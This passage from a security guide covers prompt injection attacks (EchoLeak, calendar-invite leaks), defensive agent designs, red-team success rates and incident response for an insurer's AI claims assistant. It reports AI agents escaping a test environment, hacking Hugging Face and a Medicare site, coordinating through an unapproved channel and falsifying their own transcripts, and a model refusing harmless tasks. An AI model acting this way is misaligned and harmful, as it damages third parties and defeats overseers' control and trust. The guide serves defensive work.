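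A smaller epsilon means better protection. The table shows how certain an attacker who starts with even odds could become that a record was in the training data. It ignores the small allowance for failure.

| Epsilon | Largest change in probability | Attacker's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

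These are worst cases, and known attacks usually reveal much less. But a supplier who advertises differential privacy without giving epsilon has said very little about how strong the protection is. The insurer should also ask what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single claims, the epsilon for a customer with five claims can be up to five times as high.

The noise added for differential privacy reduces accuracy. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a language model with a billion parameters scored 90.1% on a news-sorting test after ordinary fine-tuning. With differential privacy, it scored 75.3% at an epsilon of 3 and 77.1% at an epsilon of 8. Raising epsilon from 3 to 8 makes the privacy guarantee far weaker, but it recovered less than 2 of the roughly 15 points lost.

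Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) presents the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Tests detected no memorised text, but the model is less useful than models trained without differential privacy. An insurer that fine-tuned VaultGemma on claims would also have to use differential privacy in the fine-tuning to protect those claims, because the original guarantee covers only the original training data.

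For the claims assistant, the insurer can start by removing personal details and returning only text. Differential privacy would be worth its drawbacks if the insurer wanted to publish the model or train on medical records whose sensitive parts it couldn't remove.

### Familiar tools that help and familiar tools that mislead

A security specialist already knows most of the tools in the table, but some of them are less effective against hostile queries than in their usual uses.

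| Tool | How it helps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Links queries to a customer and makes new accounts harder to open | Fraudulent accounts also log in correctly |
| Rate limits | Slow down extraction and costly queries | One evasive claim is far below any limit, and copiers can add accounts |
| Less detailed outputs | Hide scores and probabilities from the attacker | Labels and text still reveal something |
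| Input validation | Rejects malformed requests and unneeded options | Evasive claims are correctly formed |
| Encryption | Stops outsiders from reading queries in transit | The attacker is one of the two parties to the connection |
| Signature matching | Catches known malware in attachments | Hostile queries have no fixed pattern |

Signature matching compares input with a list of known attacks. It works fairly well against malware because criminals reuse the same files. But a rule that blocks a fraudulent claim for $1,187.40 would also block honest claims for that amount, and someone trying to copy the model can reword a prompt thousands of times.

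A vendor's demonstration that its filter blocks 1,000 known hostile prompts shows little about how the filter would handle an attacker who adapts. Carlini and colleagues caution that systems for detecting hostile queries are often vulnerable to attack themselves. Before buying a filter, the insurer should give a tester a description of it and a week to get past it, and count how many attempts succeed.

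## Prompt injection and the permissions of AI agents

A hostile letter can make the claims assistant pay out money, whereas an attack on the fraud classifier through a hostile query can produce a wrong label. No known control stops every hostile letter, so the insurer has to decide what the assistant may do after reading one. Much of that work is ordinary access control.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

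Security staff usually learn about injection through SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent it by keeping user input separate from the database command, but language models have no equivalent separation.

An insurer might give the assistant the instruction "Decide whether to pay the claim in this letter", followed by the letter itself. If the letter contains the sentence "Approve this claim", the model processes it the same way as the insurer's instruction. Developers can tell the model to ignore instructions in letters, but that only adds another sentence to the same text, and the model may not follow it.

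David C has noticed that many people with web security experience assume prompt injection is like SQL injection. He considers this dangerous, because a team that expects a complete fix may not plan for the attacks that get through. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer rights can trick into using its rights for them. Developers can fix a conventional confused deputy, for example by having it check the requester's rights, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the risk remains.

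The head of claims can therefore judge the design by asking what a dishonest claimant would do if staff handed him the assistant's tools directly. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if the answer is unacceptable and no control outside the model changes it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions. A customer might tell the claims assistant that a new company policy requires it to approve all windscreen claims. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the model reads while doing another task. David C's example is a CV containing a hidden instruction for a recruiter's software to approve the candidate. Similarly, a garage could hide an instruction in an invoice, and an honest customer might submit it without knowing the instruction was there.

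The difference affects how the insurer should respond. Closing the customer's account makes sense if he typed the instructions, but not if the garage planted them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for both kinds of attack, although some of its designs stop only the indirect kind.

Prompt injection often works without jailbreaking, because the attacker can ask for something ordinary that doesn't require the model to ignore its restrictions. For example, a claims handler might reasonably ask a model to "send the claim summary to this address". If the same instruction comes from a stranger's letter, it is an attempt to steal data, but a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still follow it.

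A false price list in the retrieval store needs no instructions at all, since it misleads the assistant about facts.

### From a hidden instruction to leaked data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. It can read the emails and documents that its user can read. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a way to steal data through it, which they called EchoLeak.

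In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) describes the attack in general terms. The attacker sends an employee an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot reads the email while scanning the employee's messages and follows the instructions. It collects sensitive data from internal files and conceals where the instructions came from. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that Copilot then encodes the data into an outgoing request that the attacker can observe. The employee does not have to click on anything.

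The attacker needed no password, because Copilot used the employee's access rights. It opened only files the employee was allowed to open, so a check of those rights would have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw in Copilot. It tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. The researchers published their findings on 11 June 2025, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers had nothing to install and couldn't have fixed the flaw themselves. However, a company that had restricted which files each employee could open would have had less data at risk.

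GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711, with no known exploitation. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while NVD gave it 7.5. Microsoft assumed that an attacker could reach beyond the flawed component and alter some data, and NVD assumed neither. The entry also classifies EchoLeak as "Injection", a category for programs that fail to neutralise special elements in their input. The category suits SQL injection, where a quotation mark can end a piece of data and begin a command. An English sentence has no character that works this way, so readers who rely on the category may look for a fix that doesn't exist.

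The same researchers, now at Cato Networks, reported three more attacks of this kind in December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an email could again make Copilot collect confidential data. The data could then leave through a web image, documents Copilot had generated, or a code-running area that was supposed to have no outside connection. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knows of no affected customers. The fixes for EchoLeak evidently left Copilot vulnerable to hostile emails and left other routes for sending data out.

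General security skills help close the routes through which an AI agent can leak data. In June 2026, The Next Web described an attack called SearchLeak that combined prompt injection with web flaws security teams have dealt with for years. But data can also leak through a normal feature. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a calendar invitation with hidden instructions for Google's Gemini assistant. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, and in many companies the attacker could read that event.

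Researchers found all these flaws before any known theft, but that may change. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents.

### Defences that lower the success rate

Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions over anything in the text it reads. They can also mark the untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. Some add a filter, often a second language model, to look for injected instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker must then get past both the model and the filter, but that none of these methods guarantees protection.

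Training seems to have helped a good deal against known attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models, each on 949 attacked tasks that involved using tools for email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against two newer models, the rates were 1.5% (Claude Fable 5) and 0.0% (GPT-5.5).

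A low rate can have other causes, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had a rate of 2.1%, but it completed only 27.8% of the tasks when nobody was attacking, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks. If an insurer saw the same behaviour with real customers, it would have to pass half of the customers' requests to staff.

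Filters can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 61% of its tasks while under attack with no defence, but only 32% with an injection detector. Repeating the user's request raised the figure to 70%. Such figures are hard to interpret because of a flaw in the benchmark, AgentDojo. In some tasks the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the details of a bill it had to pay, so the agent could not have completed the task with any defence.

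Filters have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed sets of known attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns of the same weakness in defensive prompts and training. David C recommends being wary of any product sold as able to "stop" prompt injection. The insurer would benefit from a filter that catches 90% of attacks because it would reduce nuisance, but it should set its payment limits as if the filter didn't exist.

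### Designs that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs, all of which make the agent less flexible and still leave the attacker some influence.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
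| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Alter the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as a number | Falsify the answer for that document |
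| Dual LLM | One model uses tools and another, without tools, reads the untrusted text | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted text | Alter the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

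The third design would suit the insurer's small claims. One copy of the model reads an invoice and returns an amount, a date and a type of repair from a list of twelve. It has no tools and can't return free text. An ordinary program rejects any answer in the wrong format, compares the rest with the policy and requests the payment. An instruction hidden in the invoice could still make the model report $480 instead of $180, but printing $480 on the invoice could have had the same effect. The design reduces prompt injection to invoice fraud, which the insurer already has investigators and a classifier for.

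Limiting an assistant to returning only an amount, a date and a repair type would work badly for customers with unusual problems. The assistant couldn't deal with a letter about a disputed repair, so a person would have to.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a more flexible system that combines the fourth and fifth designs. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program that lists the steps. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text when the program calls for it. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every use of a tool. The insurer could write a rule that an account number must come from the customer database. If the program tried to send a payment to an account number taken from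 a letter, the software would block it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent passes work to others, running it separately on each agent. The average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent treated a piece of text as untrusted but then included it in its instructions to the next agent, which trusted it. This matters to an insurer that divides a claim among several agents, as Allianz does in Australia. The team's own version sends instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack in the test succeeded against it.

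These tests used no rules about where data may go, so they show only that attackers couldn't make an agent take steps outside its plan. Such a rule would be needed to stop an attack that changed the amount of a planned payment. Someone at the insurer has to write the rules, and the agent remains exposed to any attack of this kind that they don't cover.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful, because the privileged model has to plan every step before seeing the data. If a garage sends two invoices in one file and the plan provides for one, the task may fail. On a set of 112 professional tasks with no attacks, the completion rate of the five models fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points when each agent used CaMeL, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The version for several agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest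 two. If better models continue to lose less, this kind of design will become easier to justify.

### What the claims assistant may do

The insurer can set up most of the assistant's permissions with tools that a Security+ holder already knows. The holder will be less familiar with having to assume that the assistant may be following instructions from whoever wrote the last letter it read.

Like the insurer's other programs, the assistant needs its own service account. If it used a claims handler's account, it would have all the handler's permissions, and the logs couldn't show which of the two had opened a file. The insurer should also check the identities that a cloud provider creates automatically. The Hacker News reports XM Cyber's finding that an attacker with minimal permissions could take over highly privileged service accounts attached to Google's agent platform. Google replied that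 the services were "working as intended", so customers have to secure these accounts themselves.

For each conversation, the assistant should get a credential that works for one customer and expires after, say, 15 minutes. This credential lets the assistant read that customer's policy and claims and request a payment to the account on file. If hidden instructions cause the assistant to request other customers' claims, the database rejects the request. If the assistant had a password for the whole database instead, protecting those claims would depend on the model ignoring the instructions.

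Narrow credentials help even when there is no attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file during a routine review. It instead read all the settings stored on the computer, which its permissions allowed, and leaked the working passwords it found there.

Human approval is stronger than a filter if the approver has time to think. Suppose the insurer pays 400 small claims a day. At two minutes each, approving them all would take about 13 hours, which is work for two employees. Many insurers could afford that, but each employee would face 200 decisions a day, nearly all of them routine, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. The insurer could send them only payments that are above $200, are on policies less than a month old, or are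 for claims where the account on file has recently changed. The approver should see the original invoice and the payment system's record, not just the assistant's summary, which an attacker may have influenced.

Network rules should let the assistant's server connect only to the systems it needs, as with the training cluster. The program that displays the assistant's answers should not load images or links from addresses the model has written, since loading an address can send out data contained in it. If the insurer rents an assistant from a supplier, the insurer's firewall may not help. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The stolen data left from the service's servers, so a customer monitoring its own network and computers might have seen nothing. The insurer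 has to ask the supplier which outside addresses the agent can reach and whether customers can restrict them.

### The largest loss in a day

The $500 limit applies to each payment, so it does little to limit the total. If all 100,000 requests in a day led to a false payment of $500, the insurer would lose $50 million. The loss could be even larger, because an attacker can send extra requests.

A cap on total daily payments greatly reduces the largest possible loss. Suppose the 400 genuine claims average $200, or $80,000 a day, and the insurer sets the cap at $100,000. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has the same $20,000 margin as before. One who doesn't mind being noticed can file false claims just after midnight, before honest customers are awake, and take the whole $100,000. This is the largest possible daily loss, and it is 1/500 of what it would be without the cap.

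The insurer can reduce the possible loss further with an hourly limit. If payments stop when they reach $10,000 in an hour, and resume only when a person restarts them, a sudden attack costs at most $10,000. The hourly limit should be lower at night, when there are few genuine claims. Otherwise an attacker could take just under $10,000 an hour and reach the daily cap by mid-morning.

A limit on payments per policy forces an attacker to do more work. If the assistant may pay only $500 a month on any one policy, taking $100,000 in one month requires 200 policies. Criminals can buy policies under false names, but 200 new customers who all claim in the same week are easier to notice than one who exploits a flaw to claim 200 times.

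These limits belong in the payment system, like the $500 limit. An attacker could trigger the cap on purpose to delay honest customers' payments, so the insurer should keep enough trained staff to process a day's 400 claims by hand.

### How AI red-teaming differs from a penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope. The tester usually delivers a list of reproducible flaws, such as an open port or a missing authorisation check. After the repair, the tester tests again to confirm that the flaw is gone.

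In AI red-teaming, testers try to make a model or an agent misbehave. The same attack text may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because a model's output is partly random, so testers report results as success rates. A fix is also harder to confirm, since a slightly different wording may still work.

The insurer needs both a penetration test and a red-team exercise. In the first, the tester can leave out the language model, log in with the assistant's credentials and try to read another customer's claim, change an account number or reach an outside address. Any attempt that succeeds reveals a fault that staff can repair. The red team then attacks the whole assistant through letters and messages to find out how often the remaining controls will be needed.

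*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives some idea of how often these attacks succeed. It reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 0.5% success rate is for a single attempt, and an attacker can make many. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would give the attacker a 39% chance of at least one success, and 600 would give a 95% chance. At a rate of 8.5%, 34 attempts would be enough for a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and reuse what works. Some strategies in the contest worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios and against several families of models. Attempts are also becoming easier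 to make. Cato's researchers, for example, used AI agents to write and test the emails in their latest work on Copilot. The insurer's language model is public, so an attacker can practise on a private copy without the insurer seeing the failed attempts.

A result of zero successful attacks needs the same care. Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded none against GPT-5.5 in 949 tests, but the true rate for attacks of that kind could still have been as high as 0.4%. They caution that the result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones. Smaller tests leave more uncertainty. If a supplier reports no successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could be about 1%, and the result is also weak evidence about attacks that the testers didn't think of.

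Anyone who receives a red-team report should also check what counted as a success. Counting every answer in which the assistant agrees to pay will give a higher success rate than counting only the payments that went through. The testing company Gray Swan held six rounds of a public contest between late 2025 and August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants had to cause irreversible harm, such as leaked private data, destroyed data or an unintended payment. The insurer can similarly count a success only when money moves or another customer's data leaves the system.

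The report should also specify the exact model, its standing instructions, the filters in use, and how long the testers had to adapt to them. The insurer should repeat the test whenever any of these changes, because a new version of the model may resist old attacks better and still fail against new ones. Of the contest's successful attacks on the Qwen model, 95 didn't work on any of the closed commercial models, so a rate measured on someone else's model is a poor substitute for a week of testing on the insurer's own.

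## Detecting an attack, containing it and recovering

Some attacks will get past the limits on the claims assistant or the checks on training data, so the insurer also has to detect and respond to them. Security+ teaches incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection, analysis, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned, and CISSP teaches a similar one. The stages stay the same when a model is involved, but investigators need different evidence, and the cause may lie in the model's weights, which nobody can patch.

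### What to log

Preparation largely means making sure that the evidence will exist. An ordinary web log records who sent a request and when. To explain a false payment, an investigator also needs to know what the assistant read, because the instruction may have come from an invoice that the customer didn't write.

| What to record for each request | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
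| Time, customer and conversation number | Who sent the message and what came before it |
| The message and the assistant's answer | Whether someone typed a hostile instruction |
| Number and version of each retrieved document | Which other answers relied on the same document |
| Each request to a tool, and the reply | What the assistant tried to do, including what other systems refused |
| Versions of the model, its training dataset, its standing instructions and its filters | Whether the behaviour began with an update |
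| The settings that control randomness | How closely a tester can repeat the answer |

For the fraud classifier, the log needs the details of the claim, the score, the label and the model version.

Full logs are cheap to store. If a message and its answer take up 4 kilobytes and the retrieved passages another 16, logging 100,000 exchanges a day takes 2 gigabytes. Recording document numbers instead of the passages cuts this to about 400 megabytes, but only works if the retrieval store keeps old versions of its documents.

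The greater drawback is the risk to privacy. Customers' letters contain details about injuries, debts and other people, and the log collects all of these in one place, as DeepSeek's open database did. The insurer can replace each account number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same number always gives the same code, so an investigator can link claims from the same account without seeing the number. Reading the full text should require a second person's approval.

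EU data-protection law allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs it for a stated purpose, so the log also needs a deletion date. Deleting it after 90 days may be too soon. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, were still reviewing logs on 18 September, 91 days later. The insurer could keep full text for six months, and versions, document numbers and tool requests for two years.

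An agent must not be able to change its own log. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale. One technique made an agent appear to have run a different command. At the insurer, the program around the model should write the log and send it to a system that the assistant's account can't alter. The payment system should keep its own record, and comparing the two every night would reveal any payment missing from the assistant's log.

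### Nine true alerts and a thousand false ones

Suppose 10 of the assistant's 100,000 daily requests are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others gives 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so one alert in 112 is real. At five minutes each, checking them all takes 84 hours a day, or the work of ten or eleven people. Staff who find nothing in the first hundred alerts will probably stop reading carefully.

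A vendor could truthfully call this detector 99% accurate, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate, because 99,990 of the 100,000 requests are harmless. So the insurer should ask for the two error rates separately and use them to work out the number of daily alerts for its own traffic.

A second check on flagged requests can make the workload manageable. In the table, the second check is assumed to have the same error rates as the first unless otherwise stated.

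| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Second check with independent errors | 8.1 | 10 | 45% | 1.5 hours |
| Second check that repeats half of the false alarms | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% | 42 hours |
| One stricter detector that catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 6 | 100 | 6% | 9 hours |

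The two checks help mostly when they make different mistakes, so the second should use different evidence from the first, such as whether the assistant went on to request a payment or another customer's file.

The insurer can also run the detector only on requests that lead to a payment. There are about 400 of these a day, so it would give about 4 false alerts a day. It would miss attempts to steal data, but other signals can catch some of these. Legitimate requests should almost never cause the assistant to query another customer's claims, so someone should investigate each time the database refuses such a query. The insurer can also create a policy for a fictitious customer and raise an alert when anyone opens it. This kind of bait is called a honeytoken and is covered in Security+ SY0-701.

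Staff can also see signs of an attack in the daily total of alerts, without reading any of them. If a gang sends 1,000 hostile requests in a day, the single detector gives about 900 true alerts and 990 false ones, nearly double the usual total.

Even with the second check, about two hostile requests a day go unnoticed, or roughly 700 a year, so the payment limits have to contain the damage.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed

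An alert helps only if someone acts on it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face in search of information that would help them pass the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work for the AI evaluation organisation METR, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

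The table combines OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 with Hugging Face's account.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems | A failed server that supplied software packages to agents | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
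| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Related warnings in its security data | Staff cut off the intruder's network access |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly identified the source but seem to have assumed it was harmless because it was familiar. After 5 July they closed the routes they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that the managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing and failing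 to act on several warnings.

OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff let the test continue after receiving an alert two weeks before the break-in. The account of these decisions also comes from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company responded.

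Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorts the company's security warnings, and that connecting several of them revealed the intrusion. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report, says that nobody connected the warnings or raised their severity while the attack was under way. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were connected only after the attack had ended.

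The agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face production server early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. The insurer's assistant also runs at weekends, so someone needs to be on call then.

### Working out what the attacker did

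SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the most useful lessons for defenders concern containment and forensics (reconstructing an attack from its traces). Much of the forensic work is familiar to a CISSP holder, but agents can leave far more traces than a human intruder. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine, which would take one person about seven weeks of full-time work at one minute per action.

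Hugging Face used language models for the analysis and reports finishing in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own servers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

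The insurer already runs a model with public weights. For an investigation it should use a fresh copy from its registry, because the fine-tuned one may be part of the problem. The copy should have no tools, since an attacker's text in the log may contain instructions for any model that reads it. People also need to check a sample of the results. Wijk and colleagues call the AI agents they used for their analysis "often-unreliable". They also used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI gave them free.

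Logs can contain evidence that a plain text search won't find. According to noze, one such search at Hugging Face found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Responders should therefore cancel every credential that a compromised machine could reach, including those that don't appear in the log.

The analysis also has to establish whose data the attacker saw. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed some records of search queries and five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the tests. After finding a hostile invoice, the insurer can use its own log to identify and contact the affected customers.

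### Who may switch the assistant off

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. OpenAI is now building a system that ends a test automatically if the on-call staff don't respond quickly. It also plans to define which signs require escalation and who may decide to pause or isolate a system.

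The insurer can settle this in advance. If the on-call analyst stops automatic payments, staff have to process the day's 400 claims by hand, which takes about 13 hours and costs $520 at $40 an hour. If the analyst waits an hour and the attack is real, the insurer could lose $10,000, the hourly limit. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 5%. That chance is 45% for an alert that has passed two independent checks, but 0.9% for an alert from the single detector. The analyst should be allowed to act on alerts that have passed both checks without calling the head of claims.

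Containment can be gradual. The analyst first cancels only the assistant's credential for the payment system, so that it can still answer customers. If the assistant is also leaking data, the analyst cancels its access to claims and, if necessary, takes it offline. Adding "make no payments" to the standing instructions would be a poor substitute for cancelling the credential, because a hostile letter could override the instruction.

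Before anyone restarts or replaces the model, staff should copy its weights, instructions, retrieval store and logs, just as a security specialist would copy a server's disk.

### The 84 days before Australia heard

OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare site while researching medical spending for an internal test. The published timeline contains no sign that Services Australia noticed. OpenAI found the activity in a review of old records, which it began after the Hugging Face incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It had documented the break-in internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the break-in on 18 June, US time. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to discover the break-in and at least 29 more to email the agency.

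ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". That is a weak reason for a month's silence, because a company can send a short warning first and details later. OpenAI had done this with Hugging Face, which it contacted on the day it found the stolen credentials. During the month's silence, the Medicare site still had a flaw that someone else could have used.

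The email then went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. They read it on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and started to verify it on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw, informed the national signals intelligence agency and took the site offline. The prime minister's office heard about the flaw on 19 September.

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had seen patient records. If it had seen them, the same delays would have left the patients unaware for months.

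The insurer could receive such a report or have to make one. It should have someone read its security inbox every day, including weekends, and publish a phone number for urgent cases. If its assistant damages someone else's system, staff should phone that organisation's security team and ask it to confirm that the message has arrived. Legal deadlines may be short. Under EU law, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal-data breach to notify the regulator, and it can supply missing details later.

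### Rollback, retraining and removal

Eradication and recovery change most when a poisoned model caused the incident, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The insurer can go back to an older version, train a new one or try to remove what the model learned from the poisoned data.

Rollback is the quickest way to recover. If the registry has kept the older files, the switch takes minutes. The team still has to find a version from before the poisoning, which it can do by testing the middle version and then halving the range each time. With 16 versions, this takes about four tests. If version 12 passes and version 13 fails, the team can also look for the poisoned records among those that changed between the two. However, an older classifier will miss some newer kinds of fraud, and someone has to stop the next scheduled retraining or it will bring the backdoor back.

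The cost of retraining depends heavily on which training data was poisoned. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token. The insurer's 50,000 claims contain about 250 million tokens, so three passes through them with a 70-billion-weight model take about 3 × 10²⁰ calculations. A GPU that does 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 220 hours, which costs around $660 at $3 an hour. If the poison is in the text the developer first trained the model on, perhaps 15 trillion tokens, the same estimate gives more than 4 million GPU hours and about $13 million. The insurer can afford to repeat its own fine-tuning, but if the developer's model is poisoned, it has to choose a different one.

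Retraining the fraud classifier takes even less computing, and the slow part is deciding which records to trust. Leftover poisoned records can restore the backdoor, so the insurer should remove every unverified record from the suspect source, including those that look harmless. It should do this even if it means losing 300 honest claims from one garage to remove ten false ones.

A team can reduce the retraining needed to remove poisoned records by dividing the training data into ten parts in advance, training a small classifier on each and combining their predictions by vote. If the poisoned records are all in one part, only that classifier needs retraining. But each classifier learns from only a tenth of the data, and if an attacker's records are in all ten parts, every classifier needs retraining.

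The third option, machine unlearning, gave mixed results in the tests by Schoepf and Foster and in *MUBox*. Researchers in such tests plant the poison themselves, so they can check whether the trigger still works afterwards, but an insurer that hasn't identified the trigger can't. Unlearning is therefore of little use for the fraud classifier, which is cheap to retrain. It would be most useful for a large downloaded model that is too expensive to retrain, but a failed removal would also be hardest to detect there.

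Whichever option the team chooses, it has to find every copy of the bad model. OpenAI staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the attack, but they found another version in use on 29 July. The insurer should look for test copies, backups and any model fine-tuned from the poisoned one.

Replacing the model also doesn't correct its past decisions. The insurer has already paid the fraudulent claims that the model passed, and if it records uninvestigated claims as honest, the fraudulent ones will enter the next training set with false labels.

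### A response plan for a poisoned fraud classifier

Suppose a routine test shows that adding one garage's name to proven frauds changes their label to "ordinary" in 90% of cases. The deadlines in this plan start from that result.

| Deadline | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | On-call analyst | Open an incident, hold the garage's unpaid claims and send them to investigators |
| 2 hours | Machine-learning lead | Stop scheduled retraining and save copies of the classifier, dataset and logs where only investigators can open them |
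| 4 hours | Head of IT | Suspend the accounts that changed the garage's records and check whether someone stole their passwords |
| 1 day | Machine-learning lead | Test older versions and restore the newest one that passes |
| 1 day | Data protection officer | Decide whether to notify a regulator or customers, and record the reasons |
| 3 days | Head of fraud investigation | Trace the garage's training records and find out who set each false label |
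| 10 days | Machine-learning lead | Remove the garage's unverified records, retrain, and test the new version with every garage's name and the fixed set of verified claims |
| 11 days | Head of fraud investigation | Approve or reject the new version |
| 30 days | Head of fraud investigation | Re-examine the claims that the poisoned versions passed, and correct their labels |
| 30 days | Everyone above | Review which warnings staff saw and when, search old logs for the same pattern, and change the plan |

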